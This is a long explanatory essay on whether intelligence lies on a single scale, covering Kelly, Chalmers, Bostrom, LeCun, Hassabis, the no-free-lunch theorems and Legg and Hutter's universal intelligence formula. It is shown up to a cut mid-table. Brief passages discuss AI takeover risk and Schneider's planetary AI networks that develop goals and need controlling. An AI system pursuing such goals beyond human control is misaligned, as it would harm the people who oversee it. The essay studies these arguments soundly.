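# Is There a Single Scale of Intelligence? Evidence from Human Tests, Animals and Language Models, and What Arguments about AI Catastrophe Need from It

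## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether intelligence is a single quantity, like weight, or a collection of abilities with no overall amount. The disagreement is old in psychology, where it concerns what mental tests measure. It gained new importance when people began to ask whether machines might become more intelligent than their makers. In April 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, stated the sceptical view bluntly in an essay on what he called the myth of superhuman AI: "Intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept."

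Kelly granted that machines already exceed people at some kinds of thinking and will exceed them at many more, but he denied that these advantages rank machines above us overall. He thought the question of whether a machine ranks above us was, at present, about as poorly defined as whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747. He allowed that he could be wrong and that somebody might yet find a universal metric for intelligence.

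This matters because many warnings about AI compare its intelligence with ours. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks 2019). The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. If "more intelligent" has no meaning across minds this different, these warnings are meaningless, which is a worse flaw than being improbable, because no evidence can count for or against them.

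The philosopher David Chalmers, who takes the warnings seriously, examined the argument for an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) noted that the argument assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare systems by it. Otherwise, he wrote, its key terms do not "even make sense". He then assumed, for simplicity, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system.

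Other warnings are about a single ability, such as the warning that a machine will become good enough at breaking into computers to do enormous damage. Kelly's sentence does not weaken that warning.

### Two uses of "intelligence"

People on both sides use the word "intelligence" in two ways, often without saying which. Sometimes they mean skill at mental tests, such as the verbal and visual puzzles of an IQ test. At other times they mean the ability to reach many goals in many environments. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel use the broader sense in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, and count it as more general the wider the range of goals and environments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "general intelligence" in a similar sense in *Superintelligence*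 (2014), to mean common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains.

A system can be intelligent in one of these senses without being equally intelligent in the other. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can beat the average person on IQ tests, but as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, this doesn't show that they cope with the world as well as the average person does. Test scores may well go along with wider competence among people, but that might not hold for a system built differently.

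A single scale, meaning one number per agent that ranks all agents by intelligence, also faces different obstacles under each use. A mental test has a fixed list of questions, so researchers can find out whether one number captures most of the differences between test-takers. They usually do this by factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for common sources of variation in scores. There is no fixed list of goals and environments, so somebody has to decide which settings count and for how much. A server running a language model achieves nothing in a desert without electricity, for example, and a person achieves very little on the sea floor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that every such decision is arbitrary.

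Someone can consistently accept a single number for test skill among people and reject one for goal-reaching among all agents. The best-known evidence for a single number concerns tests, while warnings about AI catastrophe are mostly about machines reaching goals, which is awkward for both camps.

Neither use concerns consciousness. Chalmers based his measure only on behaviour because, he argued, systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

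### Order, distance and ratio

Even if a single scale of intelligence exists, how much its numbers mean depends on what kind of scale it is. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

An **ordinal scale** gives only order, as race placings do. You can tell from the placings that the first runner beat the second, but not whether the gap was a stride or a minute. Replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 500 loses no information, since any change that preserves the order is allowed.

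On an **interval scale**, equal differences also represent equal amounts. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. But the zero is a convention, so ratios between temperatures mean nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of an object at 60 °C, which is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6, so the ratio depends on the choice of scale.

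A **ratio scale** is an interval scale with a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful. The kelvin temperature scale has a true zero. Our two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvin, so one is about a tenth hotter than the other.

Stevens thought that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and that nobody needs to define zero intelligence. He was still tentative in 1959, when his classification, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, listed raw scores as ordinal and standard scores (scores re-expressed as distances from the group's average) as interval with a question mark. Whether the scale is ordinal or interval, a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70.

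Writers on AI move easily between these kinds of claim, and Chalmers's paper contains all of them. He defines "AI+" as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which requires only a ranking. His "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This compares two distances, which requires more than a ranking. To illustrate runaway growth, he imagines each generation of machines being 10% more intelligent than the last, and a percentage requires a scale with a true zero. The philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks the case for such growth is weak, also describes the hypothesis in ratio terms. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he writes that it predicts self-improving agents "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human".

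Claims that intelligence is growing exponentially depend on the same assumption. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a curve of intelligence over time needs an ordering of intelligences on its vertical axis. But an ordering is not enough, because anyone may stretch or squeeze a merely ordinal axis as long as higher stays higher, and this can turn an exponential curve into a straight line or the reverse. So someone can accept that some AIs are smarter than others and still deny that intelligence is growing exponentially, or deny that the phrase means anything.

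Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that Stevens's scheme is a poor guide to choosing statistical methods, and they object to data analysts who apply it as a rulebook. Even if they are completely right, "higher", "as much higher again" and "twice as high" are still claims of increasing strength.

### Comparing agents without one number

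Kelly describes each type of cognition as a continuum, so he has no objection to ranking agents on one ability at a time. We can see how far such rankings go with three invented agents, each scored out of ten on three abilities.

| Agent | Mental arithmetic | Finding the way in a strange town | Explaining a joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| A computer program | 10 | 3 | 7 |

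Anna matches Ben at finding the way and beats him at the other two abilities. This is **dominance**, which means that one agent is at least as good as another on every listed ability and better on at least one. Neither Anna nor the program dominates the other, because the program is better at arithmetic and worse at everything else. The same is true of Ben and the program, which beats him at two abilities and loses at one. The result is a **partial order**, a ranking in which only some pairs can be compared. Here, only Anna and Ben can be.

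We can always get a full ranking by adding up the marks. With equal weights, Anna has 24, the program 20 and Ben 19. If arithmetic counts three times, the program leads with 40, ahead of Anna on 38 and Ben on 29. If finding the way counts three times instead, the program comes last. The sceptic objects that the choice of weights produced the order.

But Anna comes out ahead of Ben in all three rankings because she dominates him, and every set of positive weights puts a dominant agent above the one it dominates. The choice of weights affects the order only when each agent is better at something, because some weights then favour one and some favour the other.

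Dominance also requires only a ranking on each ability, so race placings would be enough. Adding marks for arithmetic to marks for jokes, by contrast, assumes that a mark is worth a comparable amount in each. But dominance depends on which abilities are on the list. If the list included one thing that Ben does better than Anna, such as whistling, she would no longer dominate him.

### The definitions of Good and Bostrom

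The standard definition of a machine beyond human intelligence comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Chalmers and Bostrom both quote the passage. Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

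Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel).

Both men wrote of surpassing people across activities, and neither definition mentions a total, a score or a scale that includes both people and machines. Good's requires a machine to far surpass every human being in every activity. The word "far" implies a distance, but only within each activity. Distance is easy to make sense of for some activities, such as adding a column of figures, where the time taken is on a ratio scale. For others, such as explaining a joke, it's unclear whether we can do more than rank performances.

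Bostrom's definition requires less. "Virtually all" allows a machine to be worse than people at a few things and still qualify, and "of interest" allows us to exclude abilities such as whistling. This leaves some borderline cases vague, because someone must decide which domains are of interest and how many exceptions are too many. Being better in virtually all domains also doesn't always produce a ranking. If there are three abilities and "virtually all" is read loosely as two out of three, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. With more abilities and a stricter threshold, such cycles require more agents but remain possible. Neither problem rules out a machine that exceeds all people at nearly everything.

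Kelly objected to a different part of Bostrom's book, a graph that places minds along a single line from a small animal to a genius. Bostrom does write that way at times, as when he says that the AI of his day was far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability. But elsewhere in the book, as the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* explains, he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence by what they are good at. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and suits tasks that divide into parts. Quality superintelligence manages tasks that people can't do at all in practice. Bostrom thinks any of these could eventually lead to the others, so the differences may not last, but forms with different strengths can't be ranked on a single line. An objection to the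 graph may therefore not refute the definition.

### Three views, and what divides them

Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that intelligence is a large set of abilities, that any overall ranking is arbitrary, and that "smarter than humans" is at best shorthand for a list of tasks. Defenders of general ability reply that abilities rise together closely enough for one number to capture much of what people mean by "intelligence", and that agents differ in how much general ability they have. A third group thinks warnings about AI catastrophe don't depend on whether a single scale exists, since either way a machine could surpass people at nearly every activity, or at a few dangerous ones.

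Much of the disagreement between the first two views is empirical. It concerns whether abilities rise together in people, so that someone good at one mental test tends to be good at the rest, and whether they also do so in animals, within or across species, and in AI models. The answers could differ between these groups. Abilities might rise together in people because of how human brains develop, and in AI models because developers train each new model on more of everything. If the causes are that different, there is little reason to expect the same pattern in the next kind of mind.

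People and language models might not fit on one scale even if one number summarises people's abilities well and another does the same for language models. The two numbers could weight abilities quite differently, and then a model's score could not be placed among human scores.

On the third view, what we need from a scale of intelligence depends on the argument for catastrophe. Someone who predicts catastrophe from a rapid increase in intelligence has to say what is increasing, and may need a scale that shows how far apart two systems are as well as which ranks higher. Someone who predicts it from a machine's skill at persuading people or designing weapons may need only a way to assess that skill and the skill of the people who would have to stop the machine.

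## The case that intelligence has many dimensions and no overall ranking

Sceptics who deny that anything could be "smarter than humans" may be making any of several claims. The strongest is Kelly's, that comparing the intelligence of very different minds is meaningless. More cautious sceptics accept some comparisons but think any single number for overall intelligence depends on arbitrary choices. Others only forecast that AI systems will remain far better than people at some things and far worse at others. The forecast doesn't imply either of the stronger claims. Decathletes also have uneven results, but a decathlon still has a winner because officials have agreed on a points table. A different table would sometimes produce a different winner, but that doesn't make "won the decathlon" meaningless.

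### Is the comparison meaningless?

Kelly takes his main evidence from animals. He asks us to rank eight of them by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and says that no scientific evidence supports any such order. A squirrel, he says, can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, though its mind is weaker than ours in other ways. He thinks every mind is a bundle of such abilities, and he argues that ranking minds repeats the mistake of picturing evolution as a ladder from fish through reptiles and mammals up to humans. All living species, including bacteria, descend from equally long lines of successful ancestors.

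The comparison with evolution is weak, because cheetahs and tortoises also have equally long ancestries and cheetahs are still faster. The list of animals is better evidence, but it shows only that nobody has a measure that ranks them. That doesn't mean there is no order, since people could tell hot from cold long before anybody built a thermometer. Kelly also admits that somebody might yet find a universal metric, which would be impossible if the concept were meaningless, so his slogan overstates his argument.

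*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) contrasts research that looks for one intelligence behind many tasks with a pluralist approach, which studies each capacity separately. On its account, pluralists assume that different forms of intelligence may be so alien to each other that they share no dimensions. If so, nobody can rank different systems by intelligence, and the systems probably can't understand each other's intelligence as a whole. The paper's example is language models, which excel at producing text through mechanisms fundamentally different from people's.

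But we can compare the results of two systems even when their mechanisms differ. Kelly points out that aeroplanes fly in a way unknown in nature, with propellers and a fixed wing, and calls this "alien flying". We can still say that an airliner is faster than a goose and that a goose needs less room to land. We can compare two systems on any task that both attempt, and people and language models both translate, write programs and sit exams. It's much harder to combine such comparisons into an overall judgement of a system, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel concentrate on this difficulty.

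### Why any total may be arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue from a definition of intelligence as the ability to reach goals. An agent can be very good at reaching one type of goal in one type of environment and very bad at reaching other goals or acting in other environments. Humans, for example, can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. No finite agent could succeed at the great many possible goals in all possible environments. General intelligence therefore varies by degree along an enormous number of dimensions.

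To turn all this into one number, we first have to divide the goals and environments into types, and there is no privileged way to do it. We could treat language as one ability, or count spelling, punning, haggling and translation separately. The more verbal abilities we count, the higher a language model will score relative to a carpenter.

Even people who agree on a list still have to decide how much each item counts, and nothing about the items settles that. They also need a rule for combining the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for rules more sophisticated than addition, such as one that gives a low total to any agent that is incompetent at something important, however brilliant it is elsewhere. Allowing such rules makes the difficulty worse by adding another choice. They write that one model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another model, about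 as plausible, that gives a very different result, so there is no reason to prefer one total over the others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that judging intelligence by the abilities important to humans only measures similarity to people. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling, so it's unclear why humans rather than apes should be the standard. The human standard also changes, since people stopped regarding chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it.

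A better solution would be to find a real general ability that underlies performance in many domains. The weights would then reflect how strongly each task draws on that ability, so nobody would have to invent them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any such ability exists, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several separate intelligences. They add that visually working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it's far from clear that this is part of the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. If we leave vision out, we exclude a large part of what human minds do.

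This step in their argument depends on evidence about how strongly abilities are correlated. They write that a single number discards a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". If the correlations are strong, so that agents good at one thing tend to be good at the rest, most reasonable sets of weights will produce nearly the same order.

The argument doesn't rule out every ranking either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Since they define generality as breadth, this means that people have more general intelligence than a chess program does. That ranking doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of metric, because almost every plausible metric supports it. They also allow that an AI system could be "highly intelligent" in its own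 way. They reject a scale that settles every comparison and shows by how much one agent beats another. For a person and a language model, where plausible metrics may well disagree, they advise against asking which is really smarter.

### LeCun, Hassabis and whether people are general

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast in December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. He said humans are terrible at chess, for example, because good play requires searching a huge tree of possible moves and our memory is too small for that. He added that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still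 can't do what any cat can.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the term "universal intelligence" in 2007 for the ability to act intelligently across all computable environments. Hassabis instead called a system general if its architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and the large models behind today's AI both come close to this. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

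LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), where they deny that people have either kind of intelligence. They argue that even if the brain could in principle learn anything computable, which they think is far from obvious, our finite memory, time and attention limit us to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write, "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind ..." By the same reasoning, they consider the chess champion Magnus Carlsen good at chess only by human standards.

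Both sides accept that our brains are finite and specialised, and both are impressed by how much we can learn. They disagree mainly about the standard for judging intelligence. Neither side's standard is much use for comparing agents, because neither captures the fact that people can learn to do more than cats. Hassabis's standard ignores limits of time and memory, so a very slow computer can compute whatever a fast one can. Kelly made the same objection in 2017 to people who expect silicon to reproduce human thought. LeCun's standard is the whole space of possible problems, and we handle so little of it that a person and a cat would both score close to zero.

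Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of artificial general intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They propose to measure it by how fast an agent learns new skills, because nobody could test an endless list of possible skills.

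Although LeCun and Kelly both deny that human minds are general, they disagree about the word "superhuman". Goldfeder and colleagues use it freely and propose measuring progress towards it by speed of learning. But this measure has the problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. One agent may learn languages faster than another but carpentry more slowly, so somebody must choose the tasks and their weights to say which learns faster overall. Goldfeder and colleagues count only tasks that have utility, and they leave it to others to define utility.

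### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

LeCun and his co-authors also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to these theorems, if one method does better than another on some problems, it does correspondingly worse on the rest, so no method is better on average over all possible problems.

We can check this in a small case. Suppose you have already learned which of several mushrooms are poisonous, and now have to judge two new ones. Both could be poisonous, only the first, only the second, or neither, and you could guess any of these four possibilities. The table shows how many mushrooms each guess gets right in each case.

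| Your guess | Truth: both | Truth: only the first | Truth: only the second | Truth: neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both poisonous | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every guess gets one of the two mushrooms right on average, because any judgement about a single mushroom is right in two of the four possibilities. With ten new mushrooms, any judgement about one of them is right in 512 of the 1,024 possibilities, so average accuracy is still 50%.

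Experience doesn't change this result. Suppose every red mushroom you have seen was poisonous, and the two new ones are also red. Someone who expects the pattern to continue will guess that both are poisonous, and someone who expects it to reverse will guess that neither is. Averaged equally over every possible combination of poisonous and safe, they do equally well, and so does someone who tosses a coin.

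They tie because the average gives all four possibilities equal weight. In the real world, patterns that have held so far often continue to hold. Suppose there is a 70% chance that both red mushrooms are poisonous and a 10% chance of each other possibility. The person who trusts the pattern would then get, on average, 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6 of the two mushrooms right, or 80%. The person who expects a reversal would average 20%. So one learner can be better than another across the problems the world presents, even though all learners tie across all logically possible problems.

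If the theorems showed that a machine can't be more intelligent than people across the board, they would therefore also show that people are no more intelligent than lizards, because they give every possible problem equal weight. A reader made this point in reply to an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017, that uses the theorems to argue that superintelligence is impossible. The essayist had already admitted that the theorems don't weigh problems by how likely they are, and relied on a looser principle, that getting better at one thing always reduces ability at something else. By this principle, no organism could be the fittest in every environment, for example, because it would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas.

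The looser principle is plausible for an agent that is already as good as its resources allow. The same reader answered that people may be far from that limit, in which case a machine could improve on us in many ways before it had to give anything up. Kelly asks why humans couldn't be the limit of intelligence. We could be, but neither he nor the essayist gives evidence that we are. The reader compared intelligence with speed, which is limited by the speed of light, though machines can be enormously faster than we are without coming near that limit. In a later note the essayist still rejected superintelligence but conceded that single AI agents now do well at many different tasks, and expected to see human-equivalent general AI within a lifetime.

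Goldfeder and colleagues add an argument about resources, which doesn't depend on the theorems. If a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This is a reason to doubt that a machine could be good at everything computable, but people care about far fewer tasks. They also argue that a specialist will usually beat a generalist, so the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. Kelly makes the same point with a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably and none of them very well. Perhaps they are right, but a generalist could lose to the best specialist machine at every task and still beat every human at all of them.

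### Will AI abilities stay uneven?

Most of these writers agree that today's AI has an uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2026) calls these systems savant systems, which exceed people at some things and fall below ordinary human competence at others. She contrasts them with artificial general intelligence in the strict sense, which, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel report, she defines as behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks that is indistinguishable from a normal human's. She argues that chatbots already surpass us in so many ways that developers would have to dumb them down to meet this definition, even after fixing their many weaknesses. Her examples of weakness, such as trouble with counting, will date quickly, and one of the chatbots she names is Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

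Schneider's category matters because many people picture AI rising from below our level to match and then exceed it. If AI progresses through savant systems, it may never resemble us at any stage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this with climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but not necessarily by the same path. They go further than this comparison, because they think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. It's less clear whether Schneider would agree.

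Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us. They expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two have different architectures, so they think a savant system is much more likely than a machine that beats us at virtually everything. Kelly goes further and writes that "no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that machines as a class can beat us at any physical feat, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

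LeCun doesn't share this forecast, despite his emphasis on specialisation. In a Columbia University lecture reported by Columbia Engineering, he said both that he hated the term "artificial general intelligence" and that machines could reach human-level intelligence. Elsewhere he has said that they will eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent. Schneider also expects AI to escalate from savant systems to superintelligent ones, and she calls both "hyperintelligent".

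Uneven abilities alone wouldn't guarantee that people are better than machines at anything. A machine could be a million times faster than us at arithmetic and only slightly better at explaining jokes, and it would still beat us at both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore need the further premise that machines with a different architecture will always be worse than us at some things. They support this by arguing that AI systems have limited data and are unlikely to replicate every human capacity. They note that machines still struggle with everyday vision and manual dexterity, but this is only modest evidence that machines always will.

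### What these writers conclude about danger

Kelly considers an AI takeover highly unlikely but not impossible. He compares it with an asteroid strike, a risk he thinks justifies some precautions but shouldn't govern the rest of our policy. He also agrees with people who worry about superhuman AI that we should build friendly AIs with values that match ours. Much of his optimism doesn't depend on intelligence having many dimensions. He argues that intelligence is only one factor in progress, because a scientist a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles, and experiments on living cells take time however clever the experimenter is.

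LeCun's optimism also does not depend on his views on general intelligence. He told the podcast, as The Decoder reported, that intelligence and the wish to dominate are "two different things". He has also said that people would remain at the top of the food chain even if AI became far more capable than they are. These claims are about what machines will want and who will control them, so they would be no stronger or weaker if intelligence lay on a single scale.

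Chilson and Schwitzgebel worry that we may underestimate machines. Researchers can alter a picture of a strawberry so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program may then label it a toy poodle. Critics often treat such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, and they compare the errors to the way optical illusions fool people, which nobody takes as proof that we lack general intelligence.

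Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that when a machine makes a mistake no person would make, the mistake reveals only a blind spot, and that a system with absurd blind spots may be outstanding elsewhere. If intelligence were a single quantity, one such mistake might be enough to place the machine far below us. They warn that people who expect a powerful machine to think as we do may miss the signs that one has arrived.

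Schneider warns that we may be caught off guard if we wait for AI to behave just like a person before expecting anything more powerful. She argues that AI systems, beginning with savant-level language models, will link people, cloud platforms and internet-connected devices into planetary networks that develop goals and act somewhat like agents. She calls the problem of controlling these networks the AI Megasystem Control Problem. On her account, the networks begin to form while the machines in them still have obvious weaknesses, so the problem could arise before any single machine surpasses people at everything.

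## The case for one general ability

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a real general ability, if one existed, would make overall rankings less arbitrary. Many psychologists think that people do have one. Charles Spearman, who began this tradition early in the twentieth century, held that a single, very general mental ability contributes to all the others. He called it *g*, for general intelligence, and inferred it from the fact that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at the rest. Arthur Jensen, a later psychologist of the same school, described intelligence as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". On this view, a vocabulary test and a shape puzzle both detect the same ability. Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence* that many psychologists picture a hierarchy with *g* at the top and specialised abilities branching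 out below it, so someone can combine a high *g* with an exceptional ear for music.

Spearman's argument covers only people, but writers on AI have extended the idea of a general ability to animals and machines, some with a drawing and others with a formula.

### The line from mouse to machine

The drawing comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He first draws intelligence as we meet it in everyday life, on a line from "village idiot" to Einstein. He calls this view parochial, because we deal socially only with other people. He then draws a second line, on which a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end, and the line continues to the right. He uses it to argue that Einstein is nowhere near the limit of intelligence, and that anyone discussing AI needs a scale that extends well past him.

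Bostrom took up the comparison in *Superintelligence* to convey how far machines might surpass us, given that people can copy them, edit them and add to their memory. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he also described three levels that a machine would reach in turn: rough parity with an ordinary human, the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and a level vastly beyond that, which he calls strong superintelligence. He used these levels to ask how long a machine would take to get from one to the next.

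The drawing seems to suggest that an improving AI would pass us very quickly. *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, a post from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, spells out this reasoning in order to reject it. The argument is that all human brains have basically the same design, so the human range must be a narrow band on the line. An improving AI would therefore cross the band quickly and be superhuman before anybody noticed that it was nearly human.

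The argument's weak step is inferring similar abilities from similar designs. A car without spark plugs is almost the same machine as a car with them, but it won't run. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay, which appears in Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, unintentionally illustrates the problem. The reader pointed out that even a mouse and Einstein have similar brain designs, since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. If similar designs meant similar abilities, mice would be nearly as clever as Einstein.

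The argument also depends on the distances between minds, and the drawing has no units. Another reader, guessing why the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had objected to it, suggested that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot might be larger than the gap between the village idiot and a chimp. This keeps Yudkowsky's order for the four minds but changes the spacing. If the line is only an ordinal scale, both drawings are equally correct, and we can't tell from either how long a machine would spend in the human range. Yudkowsky's point about Einstein still holds, because it requires only that some possible minds rank above Einstein's.

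### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any agent. IQ wouldn't work, because an IQ score gives a person's standing within a group, and the group of machines keeps changing as technology improves. They looked for common features in definitions by psychologists and other experts, and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of this phrase mathematically. They called the result universal intelligence, which Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence.

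In each turn of their set-up, an agent acts and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but how it earns reward depends on the environment. Legg and Hutter compare this to training a dog with treats, because you can't explain to it what you want.

One of their examples is a game in which the agent wins by correctly guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

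The universal intelligence of an agent, which they write as the Greek letter upsilon, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent collects in that environment, averaged over chance events. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so no environment can outweigh the others just because its rewards are larger.

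$E$ is the set of all such environments that are computable, meaning a computer program could work out the probability of each response. This set includes the coin game, chess and, as far as physicists know, a simulation of our universe. Legg and Hutter left out uncomputable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them.

$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits has high complexity because the shortest way to produce it is usually to list the digits.

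The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 11 bits has 1/2,048. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and adds up the results.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total must be finite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They note that IQ tests reward the same preference. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ gives the same four numbers and then 58.

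These weights also mean that agents no longer all have the same average score, as they do in the no-free-lunch theorems. "Red mushrooms are poisonous" takes a shorter program than "red mushrooms are poisonous until Tuesday and safe afterwards", so it gets more weight, and an agent that expects patterns to continue will generally score higher than one that expects them to reverse.

The weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1. The formula also doesn't depend on what is inside the agent. A chess computer, a dog or a person pressing buttons would each have a score, and we could compare any two of these scores. Legg and Hutter see it as an advantage that their measure compares agents "on a single scale".

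The measure gives sensible results for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats them scores higher than Deep Blue, since it can learn a little in almost any environment.

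AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. It ranks first by design, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering that Hutter had designed around AIXI.

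Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would rank on their measure. They expected us to do well in extremely simple environments, but our brains are specialised for the information that human senses provide, and they wondered whether we would score much higher than some learning programs. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the original is only a theoretical definition and isn't suitable for testing real agents directly. A practical test has to sample environments and estimate the score.

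### Changing the reference machine

A more serious problem is that, even if we could calculate every score exactly, the length of the shortest program would still depend on the computer that runs it, just as the length of a sentence depends on the language. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Because a translation program lets one machine run another's programs, switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a few bits can reverse a ranking.

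Suppose there are only two environments and two agents. On one reference machine, the first environment takes 1 bit to describe and the second takes 2, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
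| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

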